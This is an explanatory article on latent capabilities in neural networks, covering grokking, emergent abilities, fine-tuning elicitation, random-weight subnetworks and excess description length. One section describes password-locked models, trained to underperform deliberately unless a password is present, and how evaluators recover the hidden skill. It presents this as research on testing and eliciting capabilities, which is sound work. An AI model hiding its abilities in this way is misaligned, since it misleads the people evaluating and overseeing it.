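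Grokking looks like the release of a hidden ability because the network's behaviour on new examples hardly changes for thousands of training steps, then changes almost completely. To find out whether the ability was there all along, researchers need to know what it consists of inside the network.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one grokking network does its task, then looked for the same mechanism earlier in training. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so for 100 + 50 it should answer 37.

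There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Addition with a remainder is like turning a dial with 113 marks, where going past the last mark leads back to the first. The network turns each number into an angle on such a dial. It uses several dials that turn at different speeds, which the researchers call frequencies. For frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works in four steps:

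1. It represents the inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns the dial back by wc and takes the cosine, cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. It adds up the results for all its frequencies, which gives the logit for *c*.

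A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 after any whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, subtracting the answer, 37, leaves 113 marks, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all the cosines are 1.

The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Any one frequency alone would separate the answers poorly. For example, the wrong answer 45 is off by 8, and 8 marks at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so its cosine is 0.998, close to the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, its cosine is −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 45 gets a total of 1.4 and the right answer gets 5.

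Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on this method by removing parts of its logits. Its predictions got clearly worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, but improved when they removed everything else, which reduced the loss (the measure of error that training tries to lower) by 70%.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could use two losses to measure how much of it existed at each point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its logits, and it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so the removal raises the loss only a little if the network relies on memorisation, but a lot if it relies on the mechanism.

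The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly but gradually stopped relying on memory to do so. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the remaining memorisation disappeared.

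Accuracy can jump even if the circuit and the leftovers from memorisation both change gradually. Suppose that for some new pair of numbers, the circuit adds 6 to the logit of the right answer, and the leftovers add 8 to that of a wrong one. The network gets the sum wrong, but will get it right if the 8 shrinks to 5. If many pairs switch from wrong to right at around the same time, accuracy rises steeply.

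Weight decay drives the change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a network keeps large weights only where they reduce the loss. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or another technique that discourages overfitting. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a general circuit takes longer to learn than memorisation but needs smaller weights to produce equally large logits. Memorisation also needs more weight for every additional example, while a general rule needs the same amount for any number of them. Below some number of examples, memorisation should therefore need less weight than the general rule. Varma and colleagues used this to predict that a network that had already generalised could go back to memorising, and that others would generalise late and only partly, and they then observed both effects.

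### Latent in one phase, unfinished in another

In the memorisation phase, the network could not add new pairs, as far as these measures show. It did not use the five frequencies, and keeping only those frequencies did not improve its answers to new pairs. The ability developed during circuit formation. By the start of cleanup, the circuit was largely complete but hidden by the remaining memorisation. The ability was then latent, given an extraction budget that allows filtering the logits. Park and colleagues' image generators went through a similar stage, when strengthened requests already worked but ordinary ones did not.

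Specifying the filter takes only about 22 bits, enough to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies. The filter also uses the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, so it could in principle carry memorised answers over to new pairs with the same sum. But the same filter did not help during the memorisation phase, when the network had plenty of memorised answers, so such carry-over cannot explain much of the later improvement.

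Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, which suggests the circuit was still improving when accuracy jumped. The jump therefore came partly from the release of an ability the network already had and partly from the last stage of building it.

The 22 bits also came from the finished network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone with only the checkpoint from epoch 9,000 would first have to discover which frequencies mattered. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when test accuracy would jump.

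A measure that changes before test accuracy is, by itself, weak evidence of a latent capability. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined 179 runs that grokked, across nine tasks. Its measure of internal structure often changed before test accuracy jumped, but so did training accuracy, with a longer lead on average. Anything that changes while a network memorises its training examples will come before grokking. Restricted loss is better evidence because it tests what a specific part of the network can do, and because it began to fall only after memorisation.

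Even restricted loss does not always fall much earlier than test loss. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to a task in which a network must tell whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, although one typical run spent thousands of epochs at chance.

Briefly changing the strength of weight decay and then restoring it revealed an earlier sign of the jump in test accuracy. In the typical run, changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when the jump came. After about epoch 5,500, stronger decay reliably brought it forward and weaker decay delayed it, while test accuracy was still at chance, so something relevant to the later ability had already changed. But these interventions altered the course of training and did not immediately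 make the network solve any new examples. They therefore show that the network was on course to acquire the ability, but not that the ability was already latent.

Tasks also differ in how much of the late improvement comes from building a new mechanism and how much from releasing an existing one. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers learned to answer questions that combine two facts, first retrieving the person or thing that links them. This pathway formed before the late improvement, but it did not yet work for every fact the model had memorised. Further training gradually extended it to more of them.

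Grokking may be a poor guide to large models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it outside simple algorithmic tasks mainly by starting training with greatly enlarged weights. The jumps that made "emergence" a common word in AI appeared when researchers compared models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens while a single model trains.

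### Jumps between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Performance on tasks that require such an ability stays flat over a range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

Graphs of performance against model size compare separate networks, each trained from its own random starting weights. A jump in performance between a small model and a large one therefore cannot come from an ability already stored in the small model. The jump could still give the false impression that the small model has no trace of the ability.

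Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and a test gives credit only if all *n* tokens are right. If errors are independent, the model's accuracy is

pⁿ

If *p* rose steadily from 0.5 to almost 1 across six models of increasing size, they would score as follows on ten-token answers.

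| Chance of getting a token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at a constant rate until the last step, while the share of fully correct answers stays close to zero for three models and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would get every answer wrong about nine times out of ten, so a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

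Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, which had shown sudden gains in arithmetic. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. They also kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring: requiring an exact match with the right answer, and giving full credit or none for a multiple-choice question.

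Where this explanation holds, the small models had part of the ability, and a better scoring method is enough to detect it in their outputs. Similarly, the digit classifier's logits contained information that was missing from its top answers.

However, partial credit can overstate what a model can do. A model that can only estimate the size of a sum will often get the first digit right, but counting that digit as progress towards addition assumes that estimating and adding are related skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a strict measure but rises smoothly under a finer one. The answer depends partly on how the ability will be used, since a calculator that gets 90% of digits right is useless.

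The choice of metric explains many reported jumps, but some remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) all stayed flat until the models' pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the jump on MMLU remained when they scored models by probability.

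### The same model with different luck

Most graphs of emergence show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. On one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

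At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some models doing well on the longer sums, others doing badly, and few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and the accuracy of those models mostly rose gradually.

Random variation between training runs can produce a jump in a graph even when the average score across many runs rises steadily. Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the share of successes at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% and 90%, with a jump wherever a failed model is followed by a successful one. Zhao and colleagues got smooth graphs with some random seeds and sharp ones with others.

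The one real threshold was at three layers or two attention units per layer, where successful models first appeared, quite suddenly. Models with a single layer added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never managed the longer sums, whatever their width. A network below the threshold apparently cannot learn to do longer sums. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be.

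Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The results were still bimodal, so strict scoring did not produce the two groups.

They found the same pattern in a language model, although that experiment is less clearly about learning a new ability. Training a large model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so they took the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its last attention layer and output weights new random values, and continued training on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. The table shows how the 80 versions performed.

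| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Close to 0% for most versions |
| 10% | Close to 0% for one group, 25% or more for another |
| More than 20% | About 25% or more for all versions |

Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model near 0% is not giving valid answers. Much of this jump came from learning the format of a multiple-choice test. The pretrained layers kept what they had learned, so some of the failed versions may have had knowledge of the subjects that did not appear in their outputs. In the addition experiment, by contrast, every model started from random weights and had to learn the whole skill.

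### What a model acquires when it jumps

Luck does not explain what a successful model has that a failed one lacks. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints. They also compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

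*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a summary of the work, describes one training run of a 410-million-parameter model. The probability the model assigned to the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Since probability is continuous, strict scoring cannot have produced this rise. At the same point in training, attention heads that had attended almost evenly to the text began to focus on particular tokens. One attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

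A simpler task shows why such patterns can take a long time to learn and then appear suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to take 16 binary digits and produce 16 more. Each new digit depended on whether a particular subset of the original digits contained an odd number of 1s, and the model had to discover the subsets. When each subset had three digits, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped as the model learned one subset after another. When each had eight, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps.

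The difference in difficulty is consistent with the model searching for the right combination of digits. There are 560 ways to choose three digits out of 16, and 12,870 to choose eight. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right digits, it learned the harder version in under 1,000 steps. More attention units also helped, probably because each one can try different patterns. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares these units to lottery tickets, which would explain why larger models succeed more often and sooner.

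On this evidence, the models acquire the capability during the jumps, whereas in grokking the network already has a nearly complete circuit by the cleanup phase. Baherwani and colleagues also point out that these jumps come with a sudden drop in training loss, while grokking happens after training loss is already very low. Their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their tasks were elementary, so it is unclear whether jumps in more complex skills have the same cause.

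### Fine-tuning models that are too small

A model that scores at chance when prompted might do better after some training on the task. Snell and colleagues used this to predict jumps in accuracy. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. When prompted with a few examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very close to chance on all four, while the larger models eventually rose above it.

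They ranked the checkpoints by pretraining loss, *L*, which is lower for models that predict text better, and described the scores with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*B* is roughly the score from guessing, and *A* is the slope of the improvement. *E*, the point of emergence, is the loss at which scores begin to rise. If *E* is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores *B* and one with a loss of 1.9 scores *B* + 0.1*A*.

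Fine-tuning raised *E*, so weaker models began to show the ability. The line kept its shape, and more fine-tuning examples moved the bend further. With *D* examples, the point of emergence followed

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the results. By reducing *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, the researchers could predict when prompting alone would start to work. Using only the smallest models, they came within 0.1 of the true value of *E* on all four benchmarks.

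The size of the shift depends on the number of examples, but the predictions give a rough minimum. On MMLU, the method worked with models pretrained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance when prompted. The method can locate the bend only if some of the fine-tuned models are already past it, so fine-tuning must have moved the point of emergence by about that factor or more. The factors were 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Fine-tuning on all the available CoLA training data moved the bend past even the weakest checkpoint in the study.

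On APPS, a set of difficult programming tasks, LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of problems on the first try when prompted. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models and estimated from the results that prompting would begin to work at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model that large to test the estimate on.

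Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning elicited the ability in the small models or taught it to them. Two results favour latency. LoRA moved the point of emergence on MMLU about as far as fine-tuning all the weights did, even when its corrections to the weight matrices had rank 1. Such a correction takes 6,000 numbers for a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix, which itself contains nine million. Models below the new point of emergence also stayed near chance after training on the same examples. The examples alone could not supply the skill, so the stronger models must have learned something in pretraining that helped them do the task.

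But the models may have lacked the ability before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models have the capacity for such tasks but see too few relevant examples in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning teaches them. The effect of the amount of data also suggests this, since an ability that was already present should not take more and more examples to bring out in weaker models. Prompting gave no sign of a hidden skill either. On MMLU, going from no examples to five in the prompt barely moved the point of emergence. Prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged, had similarly little effect.

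The gains on MMLU and GSM8K probably have different causes. On MMLU, some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format, which would let a model use knowledge it already has. On GSM8K, the model has to produce a chain of correct calculations, and a training set of worked solutions can teach it how. Part of the GSM8K improvement was also trivial, since a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6% of the test questions right. The smallest sets of examples that still revealed an ability often contained a few hundred problems, so any claim that the ability was latent in these models has to allow for that many examples.

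## Fine-tuning on a handful of examples: eliciting a skill or teaching it

Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning had elicited an ability or taught it, because nobody knew for certain what their models could do before it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by hiding skills. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it did not, then tried to recover the skill without the password. When the task required a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the skill.

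### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues count a capability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the capability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a test of translation. The password they used, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", is a reasonable prompt because it contains nothing about the task.

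For programming, the experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's solutions. This gives them a strong programmer.
2. They fine-tune a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one. It makes a serious attempt at each problem but gets far fewer right.
3. They train a new copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to imitate the strong model when the prompt contains the password, and the weak model when it contains a wrong password or none.
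4. They fine-tune this locked model on a few more of GPT-4's solutions, without the password, and test it on other problems.

Similar experiments used the MATH benchmark, explanations of mistakes in code, and MMLU. On the first two, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer is a single choice, which gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On programming, MATH and MMLU, accuracy came close to the model's accuracy with the password. On explaining mistakes it fell well short, unless the demonstrations came from the strong model.

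The weak model had already been trained to imitate the strong model's answers, so the locked models were learning more than how to lay out an answer. As a further control, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on more of the weak model's answers. This slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, so fine-tuning on bad examples can recover a little of the hidden ability, but good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

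The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama-7B, which often got the problems wrong, the locked models surpassed it but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Testers who have only mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate a model.

The recovery also spread to problems unlike the examples. After training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of maths, a locked model did as well on the other branches as one trained on a mixture of all branches. When the researchers locked maths and programming in the same model, demonstrations of one usually unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. Solutions to maths problems contain very little about how to write a C++ program, so the model must already have had most of the programming skill. Recovery spread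 less evenly between MMLU subjects.

### When rewards do not unlock the skill

Greenblatt and colleagues tried simple forms of reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can check answers. In one, the locked model made 640 attempts without the password, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked poorly on MATH when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there was little success to reinforce. It also failed when the researchers had trained the locked model to produce random tokens. In both cases the password still brought out the skill, so the failure of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations before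 reinforcement learning often helped.

Natural latent abilities may be harder to bring out than these artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models in each skill shortly before testing them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. They had also added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. To check whether this affected their results, they trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. Some learned the task first and the lock later, while others learned both together from random weights. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. In a follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a new kind of locked model, and on a programming task only fine-tuning could bring out its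 hidden skill.

The password experiments show that a skill known to be latent can appear after one example. But we can't infer that every skill that appears after a small intervention was already latent unless we can measure how much the intervention contributed.

### An image classifier chosen from random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) show in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* how misleading an intervention can be if nobody measures it. They built an accurate image classifier from a large random network just by choosing which weights to keep, without changing their values.

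The method gives every weight a score. The network runs with the top-scoring 30% of weights in each layer and treats the rest as zero. Training raises the scores of weights that would have helped classify the training images and lowers the scores of those that would have hurt. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
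|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, best 30% of random weights | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, best 30% of random weights | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

One could describe this as finding a classifier that was hidden in the random network all along. But the choice of weights contains a great deal of information. The number of bits needed to specify which fraction *k* of *n* weights to keep is about

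n × [−k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂ (1 − k)]

For k = 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.881. Choosing 30% of ten million weights therefore takes up to 8.8 million bits, and doing the same for the Wide ResNet-50 takes up to about 60 million. The number of bits needed could be lower, because many different selections might work equally well.

The skill lies in which weights are selected, since the network gives random answers with all its weights switched on. In the versions shown in the table, the random weights in a layer differed only in sign, and the researchers had drawn them before the network processed any photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues also tried wider random networks on a smaller set of images while keeping the number of selected weights constant. Accuracy rose, as expected if the skill comes from having more selections to choose from.

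Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* On one standard test, their selected subnetwork scored 17.29 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. With word representations taken from a pretrained model, the score rose to 25.24, or 92% of a fully trained transformer's score. So part of that score came from pretraining rather than selection.

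### Excess description length

Counting the bits in an intervention is harder for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change billions of weights. Most of those changes may have nothing to do with the task. To get around this, Donoway, Joren and colleagues measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

They start from the loss on an example, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If *p* is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is

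EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model first trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum includes each training example once, even if the model trains on it many times.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same starting model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. To give Bob a copy of her fine-tuned model without sending billions of weights, she sends him the answers one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers that are more probable under the current model. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses ℓᵢ. Even the finished model would need *L* bits per answer, so EDL subtracts this and keeps only the part that made the model better at predicting new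 answers.

Suppose two training runs use 20,000 examples each. Both start with a loss of 2.1 bits and finish with a loss of 0.1, so the probability of the right answer rises from about 23% to 93%. Each example removes 40% of the remaining excess loss in the fast run, but only 0.04% in the slow run.

| Training example | Loss in fast run | Loss in slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.10 |
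| 5 | 0.36 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **EDL** | **5 bits** | **about 5,000 bits** |

For the fast run, the excess losses are 2, 1.2, 0.72 and so on, which add up to 2 / 0.4, or 5 bits. For the slow run, they add up to 2 / 0.0004, or about 5,000 bits. Comparing only the scores before and after training would show no difference between the two runs. Five bits can do little more than pick out one of 32 things the model might already be able to do, while 5,000 bits could describe a new rule in some detail.

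EDL counts only information that helps with new examples. If the answers to four-option questions are random, a model can memorise 20,000 of them and still have a loss of 2 bits on the next one. Since its loss on each training answer was also 2 bits before it trained on that answer, EDL is zero.

A single example can still carry many bits. If a model could respond to a request in 1,024 equally likely ways, one demonstration of the response the user wants supplies 10 bits, which may be enough to unlock a locked model. A very surprising yes-or-no label can also carry 10 bits, but such labels are rare, and the average for a yes-or-no label is never more than one. Donoway and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that such a label can supply much more than one bit about the underlying rule on average.

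The result also depends on the training method. If the learning rate is too low, the loss falls more slowly and EDL rises, so elicitation can look like teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the training method the same when comparing tasks or models.

### How elicitation and teaching differ as examples are added

Donoway and colleagues suggest looking at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows, instead of setting a threshold in bits. If a model already has the skill, most of the gain from training comes from the first few examples, so EDL per example falls from the start. If it has to learn many separate things, EDL per example should rise first.

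They illustrate this with a simple model of a task made up of *K* facts. Each training example teaches one fact, chosen at random, and knowing a fact saves one bit on every question about it. For *n* examples,

EDL / n ≈ (K / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts, this gives about 0.05 bits per example for a training set of 10 examples, a peak of 0.30 bits at about 179 examples, and 0.10 bits at 1,000. After 10 examples, the model still fails most new questions, so it has gained little that helps in general. After 1,000, nearly every example repeats a fact the model has already learned.

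*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports experiments based on this measure. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought a model to a large fraction of its best performance. Comparable gains through teaching took orders of magnitude more information. In a preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that the difference in shape held for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included arithmetic and reasoning.

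In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information the models needed for a related task. The prior teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and fine-tuning that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. As with the passwords, the researchers knew the skill was present because they had put it there. This makes it much harder to argue that the measure tracks only how easy a task is.

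A single round of fine-tuning can both elicit knowledge and teach it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained language models to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The models learned a pairing fastest if they had partly encoded it in pretraining, even though they could not reliably state it before fine-tuning. An average over all pairings would hide the difference between those that fine-tuning made easier to recall and those it taught from scratch.

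### How few parameters are enough

Another way to limit what training can supply is to let it change only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

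At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. The researchers chose the parameters at random, so the choice itself contained no information about the task, unlike the choice of weights in Ramanujan and colleagues' classifier. A model needs more than twice that much information for a complex skill, so most of the information must have come from pretraining.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers that adjust a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which could hardly store the arithmetic skills those problems require. However, the 91% includes any problems the model could already solve before training, and Qwen2.5 is a favourable choice because its developers had pretrained it on data that improves its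 maths.

Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. The skill and the starting model were the same, so the number of parameters needed depends partly on the training method. This may be because a worked solution trains the model to reproduce its wording as well as its reasoning, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Needing few parameters is therefore good evidence that a skill was latent, but needing many may only mean that the training method was inefficient.

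*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many parameters the same task requires without pretraining, by restricting training to a limited number of random directions. A very small pretrained language model needed 0.43 to 0.62% of the available dimensions to learn a classification task, compared with 14 to 32% for networks that started from random weights. The paper warns that this comparison is not controlled, because the networks also differed in design, task and definition of success.

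The starting model's size also matters. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 examples of written reasoning helped a 32-billion-parameter model but did little for smaller models or made them worse.

Donoway and colleagues also divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters to find when lightweight methods such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning. These methods fell behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when fine-tuning elicited a skill, and at more than 1 when it taught one. If limited parameter capacity were the only cause, the two thresholds should be similar. The researchers say the theoretical basis for the difference is still an open question, so these figures cannot yet reliably classify a new task.

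### Few bits, but a lot of computation

All these measures count information, but a model can also gain an ability through computation. Reinforcement learning can involve a great deal of computation while supplying very little information.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how little information a model gets from reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a worked solution gives the model information. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, gives at most about one bit. The company trained a Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards gave it at most about two-thirds of a megabyte of information.

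A pass-or-fail reward often supplies much less than its maximum of one bit. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, nearly every reward is a predictable zero, and the average attempt supplies about 0.011 bits. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, likewise argues that reinforcement learning provides far less information per sample than supervised learning for most of training.

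In line with this estimate, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA corrections worked as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning on maths. In supervised fine-tuning, small corrections did worse than full fine-tuning once the dataset was too large for them to store.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a substantial skill it did not already have, even when each reward carries little information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, started from random weights, with no ability to play chess, and learned by playing against itself. The result of each game was a win, a loss or a draw, which is at most 1.6 bits.

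AlphaZero could learn from so little because the rules of chess determine which moves are good. In principle, someone who knows the rules could play perfectly with no further information, given an impractical amount of computation. AlphaZero also trained on the moves its search selected, so each game provided more training signal than the result alone. But the search used only the rules and the network, so it added computation but no outside information.

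Suppose Bob has Alice's starting language model, her problems, and the random numbers she used to generate the attempts. If she sends him just the list of rewards, he can reproduce her trained model. But he must generate every attempt again, and the model may discover a method during those attempts that it did not have at the start. The 320,000 bits are the size of Alice's message and don't include the computation Bob needs to regenerate the attempts.

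*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives a small-scale example of a few bits conveying the results of a lot of computation. A weak model tries to improve its answer by asking a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions. On standard benchmarks, this closed 23 to 72% of the performance gap between the two models. Each reply is one bit, but the strong model may have to solve most of the problem to answer.

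Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as "compute-bound-agnostic" and count this as an advantage because it lets them compare any training procedures, but it is a serious limitation when deciding whether an ability was latent. They developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work.

The bits still matter despite the game-playing objection. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that game-playing programs, because they started from nothing, needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games that a person picks up in minutes. Language models can improve markedly in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning. The essay suggests that a few well-aimed bits are enough because pretraining has already supplied most of what the models need.

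The amount of computation in an extraction budget therefore matters as much as the amount of information. Ten steps of the size that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used would involve 5,120 attempts, which leaves little chance to discover a complex skill from scratch. A run with millions of attempts leaves much more, even though its rewards still fit into a small file. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with one demonstration do well by this standard because they used little information and little computation.

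The objection also has less force against experiments that restrict the number of trainable parameters. A long training run may produce a great deal of learning, but the finished model keeps only what fits in those parameters. Morris and colleagues' model could store no more than 26 bytes of what it learned, however many attempts it made.

### When only the format changes

A few examples can also raise a score just by correcting the format of the answers, which may have happened when Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMLU. In reinforcement learning, even a competent model loses marks for formatting errors, such as not putting its final answer in the box that the checking program reads.

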